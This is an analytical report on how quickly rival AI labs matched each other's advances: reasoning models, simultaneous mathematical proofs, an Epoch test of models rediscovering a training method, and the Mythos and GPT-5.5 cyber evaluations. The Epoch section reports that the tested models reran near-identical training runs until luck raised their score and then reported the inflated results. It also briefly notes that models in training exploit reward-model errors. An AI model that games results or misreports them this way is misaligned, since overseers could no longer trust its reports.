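R1-Zero had awkward habits, such as mixing English and Chinese in one answer. To build R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a more readable style, and trained V3-Base on the results. DeepSeek then alternated between more reinforcement learning and training on examples. The extra stages raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but made R1 much better at following instructions and at competitive programming.

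### Where the hints led imitators astray

DeepSeek had also tried the two methods that many outsiders associated with o1. Neither worked well enough in training.

Guo and colleagues reported three problems with process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, since automatic judgements may be unreliable and human ones are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's errors, getting high scores for bad reasoning. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit.

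Tree search failed for different reasons. A language model can continue a sentence in far more ways than a Go player can move. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could spread, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found that model hard to train.

OpenAI's public statements had done little to discourage these ideas. The o1 announcement reported that accuracy on AIME rose to 93% when a "learned scoring function" picked the best of 1,000 attempts. That function chose among finished answers, but readers could easily have taken it as a sign that a reward model was central to the training too. After the release, Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* described o1 as a merger of language models with reinforcement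 learning in the style of AlphaGo, which is famous for its tree search.

Researchers with little compute had a further handicap. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It worked only when the company moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. A university group could have guessed the recipe correctly, tested it on a small model and given it up. Size was not the only factor, though, because DeepSeek later got clear gains from a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics.

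Hoogland had listed several hypotheses about how o1 worked, and concluded after R1's release that the simplest, "guess & check", might be right. R1 proves that guessing and checking is enough to build a model of this kind, but OpenAI may have built o1 differently. The company has not published its recipe, and Guo and colleagues caution that the methods they abandoned might work for someone else.

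### Did rivals discover the method independently?

DeepSeek had part of the method before o1 came out. It had published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It still had to apply GRPO on a large scale to a strong base model, with rewards only from automatic checks.

Other groups arrived at much the same idea. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, published Tulu 3, a set of models with a fully documented training process. The institute coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used the method to make the models better at mathematics and at following precise instructions. It used PPO, and the models did not develop long reasoning like o1's. Tulu 3 is therefore good evidence that an open research group could come up with the training idea, but not that such a group would have discovered how much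 the idea could achieve.

Kimi k1.5 was a much closer match to R1. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced it on the same day as R1 and reported 77.5% on AIME. Its paper, like R1's, described a simple approach without tree search or process reward models. Because the two papers came out on the same day, the companies probably didn't copy the method from each other's papers. They may have had common sources, such as earlier research, OpenAI's announcement or the same rumours.

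One DeepSeek experiment would be strong evidence of independent discovery if the company ran it before o1 came out, but its date is unclear. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-following version. The phrase "prior to the launch" in the R1 paper can be read as dating the experiment to before o1's release. But it may refer only to the date of the base model, because the stated purpose was to use one that could not have seen any o1 output.

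None of these projects published its results before 12 September 2024. None has been proven to have made its discovery independently, in the strict sense of having no information from the first lab.

### The effect of knowing that it worked

The timing suggests that o1's release made a large difference. No rival released a comparable model in the ten months after the Q* reports, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all did within 100 days of o1-preview's release.

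A release is much more convincing than a rumour. In November 2023, rivals had heard that OpenAI could solve grade-school maths problems at great expense, which gave them little reason to move people and chips from other projects. In September 2024, they saw OpenAI's score on a hard exam jump from 9.3% to 74.4%, along with graphs suggesting that more compute would help further and examples of the reasoning to aim for. They could also test o1-preview and o1-mini themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put effort into reimplementing it.

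The timing may have other explanations. According to Reuters, Google, Meta and Microsoft were already experimenting with ways to improve reasoning in July 2024, and some of that work might have succeeded anyway. Base models were also improving. DeepSeek released V3, the model underneath R1, only in December 2024, and its failures with smaller models suggest that it could not have built R1 from the models it had a year earlier. Some labs may have heard the Q* rumours before they had models good enough to make use of them.

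Still, improvements in base models alone would not explain why several companies released their first reasoning models within a few weeks of each other. Most likely, these labs already had most of what they needed, and decided to put it together and run it at scale because of o1.

### Did DeepSeek distil o1?

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that developers were finding it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models.

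During peer review at the journal *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. According to the revised R1 paper, the base model, V3-Base, learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The base model may therefore have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. DeepSeek wrote that it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of the base model's training.

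If the accusation means that R1's reasoning was mostly copied from o1's, the published results are strong evidence against it. Reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero only a reward for correct answers, with no worked solutions to imitate, and raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI was also hiding o1's raw reasoning at the time. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B shows that the method can work on a base model older than o1, although that model scored far below R1.

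A weaker accusation, that some reasoning examples in the base model's training data came from OpenAI's models, is harder to rule out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning examples in that data helped the model produce plausible candidate answers, and reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model already produces some of the time. DeepSeek's statement about deliberate use covers one phase of one model's training, and outsiders cannot inspect the data.

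Distillation could have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but it doesn't explain where the recipe came from. A group that only trains on another model's answers, as Huang and colleagues did, gets some of the capability without learning how to produce it. DeepSeek demonstrably had a working technique of its own.

### How long OpenAI had the technique to itself

The public record does not show exactly when OpenAI's private edge began. If Q* was already an early version of o1's method in November 2023, OpenAI had the method for at least 295 days before releasing o1-preview. DeepSeek had a reasoning model working by 20 November 2024 at the latest, 364 days after the Q* reports. On that assumption about Q*, OpenAI's edge over DeepSeek was about a year, plus any time OpenAI had Q* before the press reported it, and minus the time DeepSeek had its model before releasing it.

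But Q* may have been only a forerunner. It needed vast computing resources to do grade-school maths, so it was much less advanced than o1. If the method reached its useful form only around May 2024, when Reuters saw the internal document about Strawberry, the edge over DeepSeek was closer to six months.

Anthropic may have caught up sooner. In a footnote, Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The footnote's author found the claim believable but named no source. "Reimplemented" could mean anything from a small prototype to a model as good as o1. Anthropic also had more to work from than the announcement, because two researchers who co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* had joined it from OpenAI earlier in 2024.

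If the claim is true, Anthropic had the technique by about 26 September 2024 but did not release a reasoning model until 24 February 2025. It would then have been holding the technique for about 151 of the 165 days in its release lag. Going by release dates alone, Anthropic was behind DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and xAI, but it may have had the technique before any of them. Almost all of OpenAI's edge over Anthropic would have come before o1's release, while rivals had only rumours to go on.

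## Mathematical results reached by rival labs within days

A mathematical result is easier to date and compare than a model's general ability. On three occasions in 2025 and 2026, two frontier labs announced the same result within two days of each other. Announcements can fall this close together even when one lab had the result long before the other, so the timing doesn't rule out a private edge.

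### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. The 2025 sessions took place on 15 and 16 July, and a gold medal required at least 35 points out of 42.

On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. Three former medallists had marked its proofs. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced that an unreleased version of its Gemini Deep Think model had earned the same score. The contest's coordinators had marked its answers. Both models worked in ordinary language, kept to the time limits and failed on the sixth problem. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, and taken up to three days on some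 problems.

Neither OpenAI nor Google published its method. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more compute at the time of answering. Wei added that the training had to go beyond verifiable rewards, because a proof several pages long has no final answer for a program to check. Google said its model used "parallel thinking", exploring several approaches at once and combining them. Google also trained the model on theorem-proving data with new reinforcement learning techniques, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on IMO problems. The two descriptions overlap, but they are too vague to show whether the labs used the same technique.

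The two-day gap is also poor evidence of who was ahead. Neither lab could have tested its model on the exam before mid-July, so the contest's schedule largely determined when both announced their results. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said Google had waited because the organisers wanted AI companies to hold off until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's researchers said an organiser had asked them only to wait for the closing ceremony.

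The exam shows that both labs had a gold-level system by mid-July. Either lab could have reached that level months earlier without the annual contest revealing it.

### How soon outsiders caught up

Within days of the announcements, Huang and Yang (2025) showed in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that a model already on sale could solve the same number of problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a solution and try to improve it, then prompted it to act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap. The model then revised its solution to address the list. They repeated the examination and revision until a solution passed five times in a row or had failed too often to be worth pursuing.

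This procedure solved five problems, although in the first version of the paper the model got a hint on two of them. Without the procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned only 31.6% of the marks, even with the best of 32 attempts chosen for each problem. A later version of the paper reported that the procedure also solved five problems with xAI's Grok 4 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.

Huang and Yang had matched the score without training a model. They did not need the labs' techniques because they could use extra compute for checking and rewriting. OpenAI and Google still had an advantage over them, because the labs' models could do the work without such an elaborate procedure.

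A model with open weights took longer to appear. DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems, on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explained in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how they dealt with the problem Wei described. They trained one model, the verifier, to grade whole proofs as experts would, and a second to check that the faults the verifier found were real. They trained a third to write proofs, rewarding it according to the verifier's grades and for judging its own work honestly.

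DeepSeek had taken 130 days to follow o1-preview with R1, almost exactly as long as in the 2025 case. Two cases from one company are too few to establish a general rule, and the 2024 interval is counted from a release, while the 2025 one is counted from only an announcement. In both cases, though, OpenAI had disclosed what it could do and the general direction of its method, and a well-equipped rival published a working method about four months later.

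### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers called a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both combine products that take one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

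A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A computer can find the determinant without calculating them all. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so the computer can simplify the matrix this way and finish in a few thousand steps. The same operation changes the permanent, and the best known methods for computing the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps for an n × n matrix.

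Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists for computing the permanent. VP is the class of formulas, including the determinant, that a computer can work out using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. The two proofs show that the permanent is not in VP, so the classes differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls this question a simpler variant of P versus NP, the problem of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find.

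Anthropic proved that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), or equivalently n to the power c(log n)^(1/3), for some constant c. Because the exponent of n keeps rising as n grows, the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but supports the same conclusion. For more than 40 years before these results, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about n² log n steps.

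### How alike the proofs are

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a complexity theorist's first impression that the two papers' techniques look similar. Both papers use a difficult "compression" step and finish with diagonalization, an old method of constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced algebraic geometry.

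Chinese press reports put more weight on the differences. 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but diverge at key steps, and 新智元 wrote that the labs took different routes. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow outlined only Anthropic's argument in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), published on Computational Complexity. The argument uses a variant of a theory by the mathematician Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It settles one by diagonalization and the other by an argument about the rank of matrices.

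These accounts are consistent if the proofs share a similar outline but differ in their detailed arguments. The different bounds support that reading, because a lab that had simply reworked its rival's proof would probably have ended up with the same exponent or a better one.

It is harder to establish when each lab first had its proof. 张 reported Anthropic's statement that an internal research version of Claude had found the proof, written the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But neither that report nor the accounts by Aaronson, Fortnow and Quanta Magazine give a date for either discovery, only the order of release. 新智元 timed the uploads at 05:43 and 09:30 on 24 November in Beijing (the afternoon of 23 November in San Francisco), a gap of 3 hours and 47 minutes.

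OpenAI's proof came with about 440,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI is very unlikely to have read Anthropic's paper, found a different argument and produced all of that in under four hours, so it must have had most of its proof before Anthropic published.

### Multiple discovery

Historians and sociologists have studied such coincidences for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that every generation has enough able people, so an invention becomes more or less inevitable once the ideas and tools it depends on exist.

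The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. A discovery credited to one person often looks solitary only because other researchers drop the same work when they see that someone has beaten them to it. Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 three and 17 four.

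Chance could produce such numbers even if no discovery were inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. About 184 apples would have two hands on them, 61 would have three and 15 would have four, which is close to Merton's counts. In this model, coincidences become more common when more people reach for fewer apples. Several AI labs are working through the same short list of famous open problems, which fits that description well.

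The main objection to the lists is that many entries group different discoveries together. Ogburn and Thomas counted the steamboat as one invention by five people, but James Rumsey's boat moved by pumping out a jet of water and Robert Fulton's had paddle wheels. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), Thomas Kuhn found that the dozen people whom historians credit with discovering the conservation of energy had said quite different things. The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), which credits scientists with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a passing remark that later readers picked out.

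The VP ≠ VNP papers pass this test more easily than most of the historical examples, because both labs set out to prove the same statement and succeeded. The Olympiad results are closer to the steamboat example, because two systems got the same score but nobody outside the labs knows how similar the systems are internally.

### Why two labs finish together

At least four things could bring two labs to the same result at nearly the same time:

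- they built on the same public groundwork
- they got enough compute at about the same time
- information passed between them
- one of them published a finished result because its rival was about to

Only shared groundwork and compute lead to independent discovery. Hurrying to publish affects only the date of the announcement, so a lab that hurries may or may not have made its discovery independently.

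The proofs of VP ≠ VNP clearly drew on earlier public work. Diagonalization dates from the nineteenth century, and Strassen developed the theory behind Anthropic's proof in the 1980s. But mathematicians had access to all of this for decades without settling the question, so that work can't explain why two proofs appeared in one afternoon.

Both labs now had models capable of such work. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, described 372 results that OpenAI had released on 6 October. Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came shortly before its VP ≠ VNP paper. More compute is a likely reason for the change, but the labs may also have been using similar training techniques. Those can spread through papers, rumours and hiring, as the method behind reasoning models may have done. Two labs that find a proof independently may therefore have relied on training techniques that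 spread between them.

There is good evidence that news of unreleased mathematics gets out. On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) claimed in a comic dialogue, *Every call*, to have specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result in codebreaking that posed no immediate danger. He wrote that many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be correct. Three days later Anthropic announced an attack on a little-used encryption method. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, Quanta Magazine reported. Others had been right to suspect that Anthropic had a result, but badly wrong in speculating online that it could break the encryption that protects the internet.

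A rumour like that could still help a rival. If OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's model was close to settling VP ≠ VNP, it could have put more agents on the problem. No public evidence shows that this happened.

An earlier case led to an open dispute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Wright, 2026, *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*). A few hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had published a statement about results he and Levent Alpöge had obtained on related equations with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous researcher, argued that Buckmaster's statement raised questions about where OpenAI's method came from and whether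 private data had played a part. OpenAI denied any ties to other research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The proof can't settle the matter, because a correct proof looks the same with or without a hint.

### Why the release dates prove little

The short gap suggests that the timing was more than coincidence. Suppose each lab found its proof at a random moment in the same 60 days and published it immediately. The chance that the two releases would fall within 3 hours and 47 minutes of each other is about 2 × 227 ÷ 86,400 (both times in minutes), or roughly 0.5%. Even if both labs found their proofs in the same week, the chance would be only about 4%.

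This calculation exaggerates somewhat because it picks out one striking case after the fact from the many problems the labs were working on. But there was another same-day pair within a month of it, and two are hard to explain by chance. On 26 October both companies had announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

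The most likely explanation is that a lab with a finished or nearly finished result publishes it when a rival publishes its own. A shared deadline could also lead labs to publish at about the same time. For example, both companies spoke to the journal *Science* about the October result, and the November papers came out just before Thanksgiving.

The dates in OpenAI's file names are also weak evidence that it released its VP ≠ VNP paper in response to a rival. Its paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems, is dated 23 September in its file name, but OpenAI released it 13 days later. The VP ≠ VNP file name has the paper's release date. If OpenAI finished the papers on those dates, it held the first back and published the second immediately. But OpenAI may simply have named the second file on the day it uploaded it.

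Charles Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper containing the same idea in 1858. Darwin had told only a few friends. Within weeks of the paper's arrival, their friends had both men's work read at the same meeting in London, so Darwin's long private edge ended with no lag between the two releases.

One AI lab's edge over the other could also have been much longer than the four hours between their releases. If Anthropic had already held its proof for 30 days when it published, and OpenAI for 10, Anthropic was ahead by about 20 days. If those figures were 5 and 25 days instead, OpenAI was ahead by about 20 days, although it published second.

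### Can AI models rediscover a training method?

These coincidences raise the possibility that AI will make independent discovery routine. If every lab has models that can do research, one lab's model may soon find a technique that another lab is keeping secret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested a version of this with a training method instead of a theorem.

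The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared each new method's improvement over the existing one with SDPO's.

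Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous reading gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye reported that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, and then reported the inflated results.

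The models also struggled to make SDPO work once they had the idea, so a leak would have helped them only to a limited extent. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised details of SDPO, got the highest score by rebuilding part of it but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several experiments with discouraging results.

Other tests had similar results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the agents' research 2 and 1 out of 6. In separate experiments without internet access, Prime Intellect found that no model produced a fundamentally new training method.

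AI settled a 47-year-old conjecture in November, after failing to match one training method in October. One reason for the difference is that Lean rejects a wrong proof however many times a model submits it, while in a noisy experiment a model can keep trying until it succeeds by luck. The labs also used stronger internal models for their proofs, and probably far more compute than Epoch's 3,000 hours.

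Epoch tested only one target method, so its result is weak evidence about others. It is also weak evidence about what the labs' best internal models can do. But for the models Epoch tested, a rival's AI working alone posed little risk to a lab with a secret training method. The greater risk was still a rival's human researchers, who had invented SDPO-like methods before and could now use AI to do the engineering.

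## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5: a withheld capability matched within weeks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. The company decided not to release it to the public. By the end of the month, OpenAI had publicly released a model that did about as well in the British government's tests.

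Skill at hacking comes in degrees, unlike the correctness of a proof, so whether OpenAI had caught up depends on the test and on which version of Mythos Preview the testers used.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Google, a rival frontier lab, was one of the partners, but Anthropic's terms limited the partners to security work.

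### Six weeks inside Anthropic, and a leak

According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos to widespread internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. That was 42 days before it announced the model. Anthropic had seen signs of strong general abilities during training, so its private edge may have begun somewhat earlier.

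The model's existence was secret for only 30 of those 42 days. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. Its web publishing software made files public by default. One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model and that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

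A rival could learn from the draft that a model larger than Anthropic's existing Opus models had made a big jump in coding and security. Nolan's account of the draft doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the model. In the terms used for earlier cases, the leak passed on the bare knowledge that something worked and hinted that size had helped.

OpenAI probably didn't need the Mythos leak to develop a similar model. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising one. The leak had happened only 12 days earlier, which is far too little time to train a frontier model. The source expected OpenAI to restrict access, so this may have been a specialised version and not GPT-5.5 itself.

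### How the UK tested the two models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses two kinds of hacking test. One consists of 95 isolated "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. These tasks have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest, called expert tasks, typically require deep knowledge of security.

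AISI also builds simulated computer networks to test whether a model can sustain a long attack. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds can therefore attack a small, poorly protected network once it has a way in, but it might fail against a well-defended one.

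In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 attempts and also averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On expert tasks it succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. As the programmer Willison (2026) noted that day, anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

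Neither difference is large enough to show which model was better. The Decoder reported that the gap on expert tasks was within the margin of error. The percentages fit 105 attempts per model (for example, 21 tasks tried five times each), which would mean 75 successes against 72. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73% in its first report, so its two scores for that model differ by more than the gap between the models.

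Ten attempts at a network are even less informative. If both models had a one-in-four chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would still differ in about four out of five comparisons. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. "About equal" fairly describes these results, but tests this small could miss a moderate real difference.

### The version OpenAI had not matched

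AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved during its development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint and also covered Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
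| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Six successes against three is still weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower runs and results from other tests make a real improvement more likely.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version was the one Anthropic had given its partners. Epoch AI dates their access to 7 April, so the version was not a response to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had therefore been using a stronger version for more than three weeks when AISI reported that OpenAI had caught up.

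### Was Mythos ever far ahead?

Some sceptics think GPT-5.5 had little to match. The essay *How good is Mythos?* used public test scores to argue that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was on the existing trend or a few weeks ahead of it. The essay found Mythos Preview essentially tied with GPT-5.5 on every comparable security test. The model's clearest lead was about three months, on a software engineering test.

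Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion. Epoch combined about 15 security benchmarks into a single score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

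Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was shorter because OpenAI was ahead of the trend too. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, and on Epoch's central estimates the two models were about four months of ordinary progress apart. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller.

Epoch gives two reasons why others saw a tie. Some had scores only for the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests had also become so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. On AISI's six longest isolated tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, while GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed a token limit. The gap became visible when researchers released harder tests of exploit development.

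Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and most of the benchmarks in Epoch's score measure exploitation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had also been most worried about exploitation. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working attacks and link several of them together. In Anthropic's tests on real software, it could often write an exploit that let an attacker run any program on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do.

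The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, so part of the increase may have come from searching harder. Mythos Preview found one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software whose maintainers had already been using other AI tools. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided in a large program.

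Extra computing could also close some of the gap. The security company XBOW measured the odds that each model would find a given weakness, and got roughly 11 to 1 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5, which correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%. According to The Decoder, XBOW concluded that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Huang and Yang had made up for a weaker model in much the same way on the Olympiad problems.

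The sceptics are therefore right about the early version, and probably right that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But the April version seems to have been months ahead of anything public at developing exploits.

### Did a technique have to travel?

AISI explains the quick match by saying that hacking skill is a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working without supervision. Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's abilities the same way. If they are right, two labs with similarly capable general models will have models that are similarly good at hacking, and neither lab needs to learn anything about security from the other.

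The explanation is plausible, partly because a program can check whether an exploit works. Exploit writing therefore suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek's recipe for this kind of training had been public for more than a year.

But Nolan reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and described it as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. This weakens the claim that the skill emerged only as a by-product, though it strengthens the case for independent discovery, because OpenAI had started this work before the leak from Anthropic.

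General progress alone also doesn't explain why the April version was better at exploits than GPT-5.5. Anthropic may have had a technique that OpenAI lacked, or the advantage may have come from the model's size. In the leaked draft, Anthropic described Mythos as larger than its Opus models and expensive to run. If the lead came from size, it would depend more on compute than on secrecy.

Withholding Mythos Preview kept it from would-be attackers and from anyone who wanted to distil its answers, but it could not slow a rival that was already building its own model. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve the public, which would fit the remark about cost.

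### How long the edge lasted

Widespread internal use of the early version began on 24 February, and AISI's report came out on 30 April. The edge therefore lasted at most 65 days, plus any time Anthropic had the capability before 24 February. If Axios' source was right, OpenAI had a comparable model almost ready by 7 April, and the 65 days would fall to about 42 or fewer. OpenAI may even have reached this level first, since nobody outside the company knows when GPT-5.5 did.

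The April version kept its edge for longer, at least over public models. In September, five months after Anthropic's announcement, CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Booz Allen had tested 18 American and Chinese models for its index of hacking ability. Claude Mythos scored 80, xAI's Grok-4.5 scored 49 and OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.

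Those scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, scored only 13 alone. It performed about as well as Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to an "attack harness", a program that links a model to hacking tools and helps it stay on task and recover from failures. A rival might therefore match much of the capability without training a better model. Outsiders also can't tell what OpenAI had running internally by September.

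Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios in April that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI did so in 23 days, judging by AISI's tests of the early version. Graham's forecast looks much more accurate when measured against the April version.

In June, after the GPT-5.5 results, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that "many other AI companies" would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The forecast is about when the capability becomes common, which happens after the first rival matches it, and the predicted period began only at the start of December 2026.

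### Open-weight models

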